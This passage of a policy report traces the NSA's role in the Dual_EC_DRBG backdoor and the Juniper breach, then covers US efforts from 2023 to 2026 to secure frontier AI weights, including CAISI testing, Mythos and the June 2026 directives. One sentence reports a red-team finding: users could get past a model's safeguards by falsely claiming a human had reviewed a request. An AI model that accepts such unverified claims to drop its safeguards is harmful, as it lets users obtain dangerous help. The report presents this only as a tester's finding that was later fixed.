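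OpenSSL's version had a bug that stopped the generator from running, so it probably exposed nobody. For the others, the researchers estimated that about 1,000 processors would cut most of these times to under a minute.

### Somebody changes the lock

Juniper Networks, which sold firewalls to banks, telephone companies and the Pentagon, had added Dual_EC_DRBG to its NetScreen products in 2008. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), some Juniper engineers knew of the suspected backdoor, but the Defense Department made the generator a condition of certain future contracts. The Pentagon declined to discuss this, and Juniper has told Congress only that a customer asked for the generator.

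Juniper used its own value of Q and has never explained how it chose it. In 2012 intruders broke into its source code and replaced that value. Bloomberg, citing an internal document and people involved in the investigation, identified them as APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper shipped the altered software for about three years before announcing in December 2015 that it had discovered the change.

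For *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues bought one of the firewalls, installed a Q whose secret they knew, and decrypted a private connection using only its recorded traffic. Because of a programming error, the second generator that Juniper had said scrambled the output of the first never ran. The laboratory that certified the product had not noticed the error. Ordinary tests of the output could not have revealed the change of Q, because the numbers look random to anyone without the secret.

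NSA staff use the term "nobody but us" for a weakness that only they can exploit. Juniper's case shows how others can exploit such a weakness even if the NSA keeps its secret safe. The intruders installed a point of their own, so they did not have to steal d. Juniper's lawyer told Congress that the generator had neither caused nor aided the break-in. Matthew Green, one of the researchers, conceded in CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* that this is technically true, since the intruders got in by other means. But because of the generator, they needed only a tiny edit to be able to read customers' traffic. NSA officials told a senator's staff in 2018 that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report on the episode, and later said that they could not find it.

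### The NSA's account

Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive arm from 2003 to 2011, gave an innocent explanation at a conference in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator in the standard so that it could certify its own equipment. He had expected nobody else to use something so slow and ugly, and had been happy to let others choose their own points. He also challenged critics to show that they could recover data in practice.

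The published tests largely meet that challenge, although they used substitute points, as any outsider's test must. George also leaves out the payment to RSA Security and the instruction to Johnson not to discuss a safer way of making Q. A senior NSA official wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator once researchers found the possible backdoor, and called its failure to do so regrettable. He did not say whether the NSA held the secret number.

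No public document proves that it did, but the circumstantial evidence is much stronger than anything critics had against the tables in DES. The weakness was also harder to see than a short key, because it lay in a constant that looked like any other random number. A rule for securing model weights could create the same problem if it required labs to use a particular encryption product or security chip whose design they could not examine.

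### The outside review of NIST

NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate. The committee recruited seven experts, including Vint Cerf of Google, Edward Felten of Princeton and Steve Lipner of Microsoft. Each expert wrote a separate assessment. The committee's 2014 report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, concluded that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted." It urged NIST to hire more technical staff, bring in academics and hold open competitions where it could.

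The experts differed about the NSA's intentions. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor. Lipner saw no clear sign that the NSA or NIST had deliberately tried to weaken the generator, but found that NIST's incomplete records made it hard for NIST to document what it had decided and why. Both thought NIST had acted in good faith and should keep consulting the NSA, whose advice had improved earlier standards.

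Felten reported that, according to a NIST staff member, the agency had asked whether it thought there was a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to publish an algorithm that could have one. NIST could have answered the second question without judging the NSA's honesty. It could have settled the matter by picking new points at random in a public ceremony.

The review also disclosed that the two agencies had replaced their 1989 agreement in 2010. The new agreement dropped the appeal process that could freeze a NIST project, but a joint group still had to assess techniques for their effect on national security before NIST made them public. NIST told the reviewers that it would now credit the NSA wherever the agency had contributed. In March 2016, NIST finished a revised procedure for its cryptographic standards that included the review's recommendations.

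Companies trusted Dual_EC_DRBG because it had NIST's name on it, but the judgement behind it was largely the NSA's. This suggests that an agency is not safe simply because it is civilian. A NIST rule for frontier labs would carry the same risk if NIST relied on secret advice about state attackers that it could not evaluate.

### Separate the two missions, or join them

President Obama appointed a review group after Snowden's disclosures. In December 2013, it recommended that the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, become a separate agency, according to the text quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016). The new agency would have stayed in the Defense Department and reported to the Secretary's cyber policy staff. It would not have been civilian, but the split would have removed the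 conflict because its staff would no longer have worked for the person in charge of intercepting communications. The group also said the government should not undermine encryption standards.

In February 2016 the NSA announced a reorganisation called NSA21 (NSA, 2016). Volz (2016) reported that it would take two years and went against the review group's advice. A new Directorate of Operations took in the operational staff of both the spying and the defensive arms. Admiral Michael Rogers, the director, complained of "walls of granite" between the two arms, in remarks quoted by the South China Morning Post.

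Supporters thought the two jobs had become one. Adam Schiff, a Democratic congressman, argued that the line between collecting intelligence and protecting American information was "virtually nonexistent" in cyberspace (Fortune, 2016). In a single unit, hackers could immediately tell the defenders what they had learned.

The same closeness could discourage companies from reporting unpatched flaws to the NSA, because after the merger they had less assurance that its defenders would see a report before its hackers did. Keeping the two sides separate before the merger had not prevented Dual_EC_DRBG, however, since the NSA official who defended it in public came from the defensive side. Moving that side to another agency might have helped, but only if it also stopped taking requests from the NSA's spies.

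### Stolen tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. The public still does not know who the group was or how it got the tools. In April 2017 it published EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Former officials said the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The agency reportedly told Microsoft only after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch in March, a month before EternalBlue was published.

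Many organisations had not installed the patch by 12 May, when the WannaCry attack began. WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in the NotPetya attack, which the White House estimated did more than $10 billion of damage.

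Hacking tools are like model weights in that the owner cannot recall a stolen copy. The NSA's security is also close to what RAND recommends at its highest level, with isolated networks, guarded buildings and staff who have passed background checks. Even so, insiders besides Snowden took secrets home. Harold Martin, a contractor, hoarded classified material for about two decades. Prosecutors estimated that investigators had seized 50 terabytes of data from him, although not all of it was classified. The set of weights in RAND's example takes up two terabytes. Nghia Pho, who helped develop the agency's hacking tools, also kept classified files at his house. Prosecutors did not publicly tie either man to the Shadow Brokers.

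Civilian agencies have also had serious breaches. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2020 suspected Russian spies used altered software from the company SolarWinds to enter the networks of several departments, including Commerce, which contains NIST, and Homeland Security, which contains CISA. The public evidence does not allow a fair ranking of the NSA against civilian agencies, because the NSA can conceal losses that they would have to announce. It suggests, though, that the NSA is better at keeping out remote intruders than at stopping its own staff from taking secrets.

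An agency could inspect frontier labs without holding copies of their weights, but it would collect floor plans, test results and lists of unrepaired weaknesses from every lab. Thieves who obtained these records could use them to plan a theft. Leaving most of the records at the labs would limit the damage from a breach at whichever agency did the inspections.

### What the NSA offers defence contractors

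The NSA partly reversed its reorganisation in October 2019, when it opened a Cybersecurity Directorate. The directorate gave defence its own leadership again, but kept it close to the intelligence defenders needed. It was responsible for protecting national security systems and military suppliers, many of them small firms that could not afford a team to watch for foreign spies.

The NSA began to offer defense contractors free cybersecurity services. One blocks a firm's computers from reaching web addresses known to be malicious. Another scans the firm's internet-facing equipment for weaknesses, and a third passes on warnings drawn from unpublished NSA intelligence. Any company with a Defense Department contract, or with access to the department's non-public information, can apply. The NSA counted about 300 partners by the end of 2022.

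Anne Neuberger, the directorate's first head, said in 2020 that filtering web addresses could hinder 92 per cent of malware attacks. The figure came from the NSA's own analysis of a service it was promoting, and firms could buy similar filtering elsewhere. The NSA's warnings are harder to replace, because no commercial supplier can legally intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages. This work is the best public evidence that the NSA can help private companies, and the fact that companies joined voluntarily supports that conclusion.

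The agency also became more willing to report flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft of a serious error in how Windows checked digital certificates. The error allowed a forger to substitute an elliptic-curve point for which the forger knew the secret. For the first time, the agency let Microsoft credit it publicly.

All this concerns threat intelligence and voluntary help. Companies could leave the programme, and the NSA did not write their security rules or punish them. The filtering service shows the agency or its contractor which sites a firm's computers look up. A defence supplier may accept this modest loss of privacy more easily than a lab with millions of customers. A lab without defence work would not have qualified.

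### An open contest for quantum-resistant encryption

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve systems. In December 2016 NIST invited researchers worldwide to propose replacements, using the open approach that had produced AES. It received 82 entries and accepted 69 as complete. Over three rounds, cryptographers attacked one another's designs in public while NIST published its reasons for keeping or dropping each one.

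The method exposed weaknesses that the designers had missed. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, broke a version of Rainbow, one of seven finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST chose four winners and kept several other designs for further study. One of these, SIKE, had withstood public examination since 2017, but within weeks of NIST's announcement two researchers in Belgium broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

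Some suspicion remained despite the contest. NIST had consulted the NSA during it, though an NSA official said the new standards had no backdoors. In August 2022 Bernstein, who had worked on several entries, sued NIST for records of those discussions. But the NSA had not supplied the winning designs, and anyone could examine where their constants came from. In September 2022 the NSA chose two of the four winners for use in national security systems. NIST published the first finished standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after its call for entries.

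## 2023 to May 2026: the first federal policies on securing frontier labs

In autumn 2023, two parts of the government took up the theft of AI models. The NSA announced a new AI Security Center on 28 September, and on 30 October President Biden ordered labs to tell the government how they protected their weights. Several more policies followed, but only one specified how a company should store weights. It covered certain data centres abroad, and the Trump administration withdrew it before anyone had to comply.

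### Advice from the NSA, reports to Commerce

The NSA founded its AI security centre after a study in which it identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to the Associated Press's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). General Paul Nakasone, the agency's director, placed the centre inside the office that already worked with defence contractors. He wanted it to use foreign intelligence to help develop guidelines and ways of judging risk. He also promised that it would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property (The Washington Times, 2023), though labs had no duty to follow the centre's advice.

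Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make AI companies report on their security. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring regular reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", defined as a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Each company had to report who owned and held the weights, how it protected them physically and digitally, how it guarded its training runs against sophisticated attackers, and the results of its own safety tests.

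Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any large computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold for models in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days.

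The order required labs only to report information about their weights, so a lab that kept them on a poorly guarded server could comply by disclosing that. It also directed NIST to extend its secure software framework to AI, but companies could choose whether to follow this guidance. Commerce had to consult the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, among others, about which models to cover, so the intelligence agencies had some say in the scope of a civilian department's rule.

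President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation ended the government's only general power to ask a lab how it protected its weights.

### The 2024 memorandum

The Commerce Department also set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a memorandum that divided the work on AI between the institute and the national security agencies.

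The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided model testing by level of secrecy. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release. The NSA had 120 days to develop a rapid classified test of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks, and the Energy Department had the same time to prepare tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Any agency that tested a model had to send the results to the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the company, so a lab would deal mainly with civilians even when the NSA had run the test.

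Another part of the memorandum dealt with theft and gave the intelligence side the larger role. It warned that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to take the results of American AI research. White House security staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities so that agencies would notice more threats to AI companies. ODNI then had to list, with other departments, the points in the AI supply chain that foreigners could most plausibly attack. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose anything that made a powerful model much cheaper to recreate or use, a description that fits model weights.

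The memorandum also asked the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA's AI centre to publish unclassified advice on AI security where appropriate. NIST's institute was not on that list, but it had to write guidance on how developers could test their own security measures. The memorandum therefore called for intelligence and advice on protecting weights, but set no standard and gave nobody a right to inspect a lab. After the 2023 order ended, the institute continued to test models under Trump through voluntary agreements.

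### An export rule that set a security standard

In January 2025, a week before Biden's term ended, the Commerce Department's export office issued a rule on the spread of AI chips and models. It would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The rule covered only the most advanced closed models and, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, did not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download.

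The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) let companies from the United States and a list of close allies keep controlled weights in many other countries if the data centre met a security standard. Much of this standard came from other agencies.

| Subject | What a data centre had to do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | Meet the strictest tier of FedRAMP, plus extra controls | NIST's catalogue of security controls |
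| AI practices | Follow all the advice in an NSA information sheet on deploying AI securely | NSA, with linked actions from CISA |
| Storage | Keep weights on devices that no other organisation uses | The rule itself |
| Output | Limit every connection to the data rate that its legitimate work needs | The rule itself |
| Building | No windows in server areas; constant guard patrols, or alarms with a 15-minute response | Partly Defense Department building criteria |
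| Staff | Vet everyone with access and run an insider-threat programme | Partly CISA's guide |

The output requirement used the size of the weight file, as RAND had suggested. If a connection's normal data rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers. For weights that fill two terabytes, the figure in RAND's example, the dividing line would be

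2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes a second.

RAND's illustrative limit of one megabyte a second is about eight times higher, so a connection running at that speed would have needed the narrow interface.

A private assessor approved under the FedRAMP programme had to certify each year that the data centre met the computer security controls, and the export office could see the certificate. Companies that obtained chips through the rule's special authorisation also had to let the office audit their records and facilities. A company that broke the terms could lose its authorisation and be refused chips or licences, a strong threat to anyone who wanted to build data centres abroad. Commerce had thus turned advice from the NSA into a condition that a civilian office would enforce.

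The standard's FedRAMP tier and output limits brought it close to RAND's SL4 in places, but it did not require SL5's isolated network. The larger gap was that export law let Commerce attach conditions only to weights that left the country, so a lab could store the same weights in the United States without meeting any of them.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet the main security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule and told staff not to enforce it. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdens on companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries that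 the rule treated as second-tier, but did not specifically criticize the security standard. The withdrawal is weak evidence about whether labs could have met the standard, because nobody had tried and the administration had other reasons to object.

### The AI Action Plan and CAISI's resources

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI kept the institute's voluntary tests.

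The administration took up data-centre security the next month in its AI Action Plan, a list of policy recommendations. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) highlights its call for new technical standards in this field. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the job jointly to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI. The plan thus treated the work as needing both civilian and secret expertise, but it didn't specify who would decide if those bodies disagreed.

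The plan also set no standard. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) called it an ambitious foundation but noted that it left open questions about authority and implementation. In spring 2026, *After Mythos* (Rosen and Covino) was still urging the White House to speed up work on standards for high-security data centres with much the same agencies.

CAISI had little money for a larger role. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, of which $10 million came from Congress and the rest from a government technology loan. That is less than a tenth of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. Britain's equivalent institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. CAISI's talent was a better reason to give it a larger role. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led work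 at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and people in Washington widely regarded the small team as among the government's strongest on AI.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. This brought the number of participating labs to five, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, which they had recently renegotiated. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. Earlier tests of Anthropic's models had found that a user could get past the safeguards by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed a request, and Anthropic fixed this. When assessing a risk required secret knowledge, CAISI could draw on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce,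 a group it chaired that included staff from the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies.

This experience was all in testing models. The agreements gave CAISI a working relationship with the labs, which would help it draft a security standard, but they didn't make it an inspector.

Some tests would also make CAISI a target for theft. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says that some evaluations need full access to a model's weights, so the tester has to run the model on its own computers. It proposes an isolated SL5 facility for this, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. It warns that without such a facility, the government could not hold frontier weights safely enough to keep the risk of theft acceptable. Any agency that tests models this way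 would have to meet at least the security standard it expected of the labs.

CAISI's independence was also in doubt. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had given up Anthropic shares to take the post, but officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him. In May, Commerce deleted the web page about the new testing agreements without explanation. No statute protected the centre's existence or its duties, so the White House could change either.

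### Mythos and the fight over who would lead

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's cyberattack capabilities. It instead gave the model to a limited group of defenders so they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview's abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

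Much of the earlier argument for guarding weights concerned keeping the American lead over China. Mythos added a more immediate danger, since a thief could use a copy to attack hospitals or power companies. Withholding the model may also have made theft more attractive, because rivals could not distil it without access to its outputs.

Until then, the administration had resisted regulating AI. In early May, newspapers reported that the White House was considering an order to vet new models before their release. The administration's relations with Anthropic made this awkward. In March, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the label "Orwellian". Yet The Daily Signal reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies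 bypass the Pentagon's label.

Commerce Department officials and national security aides then split sharply over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models, according to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. One person called the dispute a "knife fight". Lawfare's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on cybersecurity, proposed a new evaluation centre inside ODNI.

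Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, report that the Treasury Secretary thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third camp, allied with industry, that resisted new controls. Within four days in May, the administration signaled that it was considering mandatory vetting, then backed away, leaving lobbyists unable to say what its policy was.

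These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources and contain more about who wanted power than about why. Each side had a reasonable claim. Commerce already had agreements with all five labs and a team that knew how to test their products. The intelligence agencies knew how foreign hackers worked and could judge whether a model's abilities would be new to those hackers. The 2024 memorandum was meant to use both, with the NSA doing classified tests while a civilian body dealt with the companies. A centre inside ODNI would have moved much more of the work to the intelligence side.

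The reported plans covered testing models and did not include rules for storing weights, but the outcome still mattered for weight security. An agency that tests models before release is among the first to learn which weights would be most dangerous if stolen. It also gets to know the labs' staff, and Congress or the president might find it convenient to give the same agency further duties.

On 21 May the White House postponed the order again. CIO Dive reports that Trump had scrapped a version after industry objected. On 2 June he signed a revised text, Executive Order 14409. It encouraged labs to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

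### Early proposals for a shared role

Outside experts had been working on ways to use the two kinds of agency together since before the Action Plan. They mostly agreed that the NSA should tell labs about threats. Rosen and Covino suggested extending the NSA's partnership programme for defence contractors to frontier labs and the data centres that hold their weights. Taking part would be voluntary, and the NSA would help detect and analyse attacks. This small change would open the programme to labs without defence work. It would help mainly against hackers who break in through the network, and less against bribed employees or tampered hardware.

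The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* called for AI labs to receive classified briefings, as other critical industries do. Its main concern was models that a lab uses internally and has not announced. Chinese hackers who target these models might learn more about them than American officials know, because labs have no general duty to tell the government that they exist. CSET wanted labs and agencies to warn each other, because labs see attacks on their own systems that the agencies might miss. It suggested the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, as a single point of contact.

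Proposals differed more on who should write the security standard. The Cipher Brief's article proposed that CISA, the NSA and the FBI regularly issue voluntary guidelines, and did not include NIST. It also suggested that the government work with industry on requirements like those in the January 2025 export rule. CSET wanted CAISI and the intelligence agencies, especially the NSA, to explore together how companies could reach the highest levels of security. It warned that even making those levels possible could take years, because a lab has to protect the weights while large numbers of strangers use the model.

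Rosen and Covino proposed a way to find out what this would cost. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI would draft standards for high-security data centres while running a small trial with industry, in which a real model would answer questions under advanced security measures. The agencies would also fund research on tamper-resistant hardware and on confidential computing, which shields data while a processor works on it. The trial could settle some disputes among RAND's experts, such as whether output limits would hurt legitimate customers.

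Egan and colleagues wanted CAISI to be the lead agency on AI risks across the government. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would have gone further by making CAISI's director the president's principal adviser on those risks, with the right to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing. Rosen and Covino wanted ODNI to collect AI threat information from across the government, because much of it is secret, and CAISI to handle reports from companies and outside testers. The Cipher Brief's article proposed that the president declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency in charge of helping the sector, but did not name the agency.

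Any civilian lead would need a larger budget. Rosen and Covino asked for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than five times its budget at the time. The Federation of American Scientists proposal estimated $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up facilities. Those sums would mainly pay for testing models, so a serious programme to inspect labs' security would cost extra.

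The plans offered much less on compliance. Rosen and Covino suggested that the government accredit private auditors of frontier developers and possibly make accreditation a condition of federal purchases. A lab that refused the NSA's help, ignored the guidelines and sold nothing to the government would usually have faced no penalty. The Federation of American Scientists proposal called for the White House to study whether existing laws, including the Defense Production Act, could fill gaps in the government's powers. Biden had used that act in 2023 to make the labs report on their weights.

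## June to December 2026: the NSA moves to the centre

Between 2 and 12 June 2026, President Trump signed three directives on AI and computer security. They let the NSA's director decide how capable of cyberattack a model must be before it gets special treatment, and left NIST as an adviser. One paragraph offers labs voluntary help in protecting their technology from theft, but the word "weights" does not appear in any of the three documents.

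| | Executive Order 14409 (2 June) | NSPM-11 (5 June) | NSPM-12 (12 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Cyber defence, and early government access to powerful models | Military and intelligence use of AI | Security of national security systems |
| NSA director's part | Sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Offers security help to willing companies, with the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence | Approves security standards and issues emergency directives |
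| NIST's part | Adviser | None | Its standards are the minimum unless a committee decides otherwise |
| What a lab must do to protect its weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless it runs a national security system for an agency |

### Executive Order 14409 and the classified threshold

Most of the order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending computer networks against attackers who use AI. It required CISA to issue new directives to civilian agencies, and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and industry to find software flaws and distribute patches. Section 3 concerns frontier labs, and gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to do two things.

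They first had to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The director does not have to consult NIST about the threshold, despite CAISI's experience in testing models, although the three bodies had to consult NIST about section 3 as a whole.

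The order does not make clear who applies the threshold to a particular model. Developers may ask "the Federal Government" whether a model they are building qualifies. The NSA is the most likely to answer, since its director set the threshold, although CISA or CAISI could also run the tests.

The second job was to design a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners". These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait considerably longer.

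The signed order cuts the access period from the 90 days planned in May to 30, and it does not mention ODNI, where Cairncross had wanted an evaluation centre. The intelligence agencies still fared better than Commerce, but through the NSA rather than ODNI.

Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval for a new model, so a lab may refuse to take part, at least under this order. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a lab that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to challenge the decision.

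These provisions concern what a model can do and who sees it first. The order addresses theft only in its opening statement of policy, which promises to protect American intellectual property from adversaries. Its one provision on securing a lab's models requires suitable rules on cybersecurity, insider risk, confidentiality and permitted use when the lab gives the government access. Those rules protect the lab from careless or overreaching officials. The order does not specify whether "access" means a copy of the weights or just the ability to send the model questions. If the NSA held a copy, thieves could target the agency as well as the lab.

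The threshold would also be a poor guide to which weights need the most protection, because it measures only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below it.

### NSPM-11 and help for willing companies

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. Most of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is about buying AI systems quickly and using them widely. Section 4(c) deals with the security of the companies that build them. It gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, working through its AI Security Center, 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies".

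The partnerships may include:

- threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which teams attack an AI system to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and digital protection for data centres
- technical support like that which defence suppliers already receive

This list covers more routes to theft than Rosen and Covino's plan to open the NSA's contractor services to labs. Vetting deals with bribed or planted employees, and guarding the building deals with intruders who get near the equipment. The final item could also open NSA services to a lab with no defence contracts.

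Vetting is the most sensitive of these offers. The government holds information about foreign intelligence services that labs cannot get, and a warning about one applicant might prevent a theft that no technical measure would stop. But the memorandum does not specify what officials may pass on about a private employee, or how someone who loses a job over that information could respond to it. Labs employ many foreign researchers, who would probably attract the most scrutiny.

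The paragraph sets no security standard and gives nobody the right to inspect or punish a lab. It also groups theft with "malicious distillation attacks". The most useful item on the list against those attacks is probably intelligence on who is behind a suspicious group of customer accounts.

Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, none of them from Commerce, and gave NIST no task in it. The memorandum also cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, which had made NIST's institute the normal channel between the testing agencies and the labs. It did not replace that channel. CAISI still had its voluntary agreements with the labs, but other agencies were no longer under presidential instruction to work through it.

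Two other provisions relate indirectly to the security of weights. Officials had 90 days to write a computing power plan, which should include AI facilities with "high security requirements". These facilities resemble the government-owned SL5 data centres that Nevo proposed, though the memorandum doesn't specify a security level and the work depends on funding. The NSA, the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence also had to write basic AI security practices for the government's national security work. A lab that sells to those agencies might have to follow some of these practices under its contracts.

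The memorandum also requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on autonomous weapons. A lab in such a dispute might hesitate to show its security weaknesses to the same department, even if the officials offering help play no part in contracts.

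Civil liberties groups objected to NSPM-11 for other reasons. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy while it hurried AI into intelligence and military work. That complaint is about how agencies use AI, but it becomes relevant to weight security if an agency eager to collect data also gains access to the labs' computers, which hold customers' conversations.

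### NSPM-12 and the end of NSD-42

The third directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), replaced NSD-42, the 1990 order under which the NSA's director had managed the security of national security systems. The new memorandum keeps the director as national manager of these systems, with the power to approve standards, certify products and assess the systems' security. The director must tell an agency's chief information officer before examining its systems.

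Even national security systems must match or exceed the protection in NIST's standards unless the Committee on National Security Systems, which governs them, decides otherwise. The committee may adapt a NIST standard, and it has a separate policy on commercial encryption. NIST, a civilian agency, therefore sets the default minimum for the military and intelligence agencies, and specialists add to it. The same arrangement could work for frontier labs, but NSPM-12 does not extend it to them.

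Commerce now has a smaller role on that committee. NSD-42 had given the Commerce Secretary a place on the senior policy body for these systems. The committee that now issues binding directives has four members, representing the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the president's budget office and the NSA. A member of the National Security Council's staff chairs it. The Commerce Secretary can only recommend an adviser, who may also be represented in a separate policy group.

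The NSA also lost some authority. In 2022 Biden had let its director issue binding directives to agencies. Under NSPM-12, the director can still issue emergency directives for serious threats, but the power to issue longer-lasting ones moves to the committee. NSPM-12 is also public, whereas NSD-42 was at first classified.

The memorandum does not cover a lab's own servers. An emergency directive can apply to a system that a company operates for an agency, so a lab that ran a model on a classified military network might have to make changes there, but the directive would not affect the copy of the same weights in the lab's commercial data centre.

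### An export letter and an unpublished framework

Commerce sent Anthropic its export letter about Mythos and Fable on the day Trump signed NSPM-12, ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing. The letter did not formally conflict with the order, because the disclaimer covers only section 3 and Commerce relied on export law. But it showed labs that the voluntary system was backed by a compulsory power held by a civilian department.

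It also showed that parts of government could seriously obstruct each other. The NSA had been using Mythos Preview that spring, and an export office put the agency's access to this cyber tool at risk by taking an action that led Anthropic to withdraw its models. NSPM-11, signed a week earlier, had called for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay".

The framework for early access was due on 1 August. The administration has not published it, so outsiders know little more than the outline in the June order. They cannot tell how a lab asks for a decision, what the government may do with a model during the 30 days, or how it must protect what it receives. The threshold is also classified. A lab with cleared staff may learn some of this, and the order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". But no public document lets a smaller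 developer work out whether its next model will qualify.

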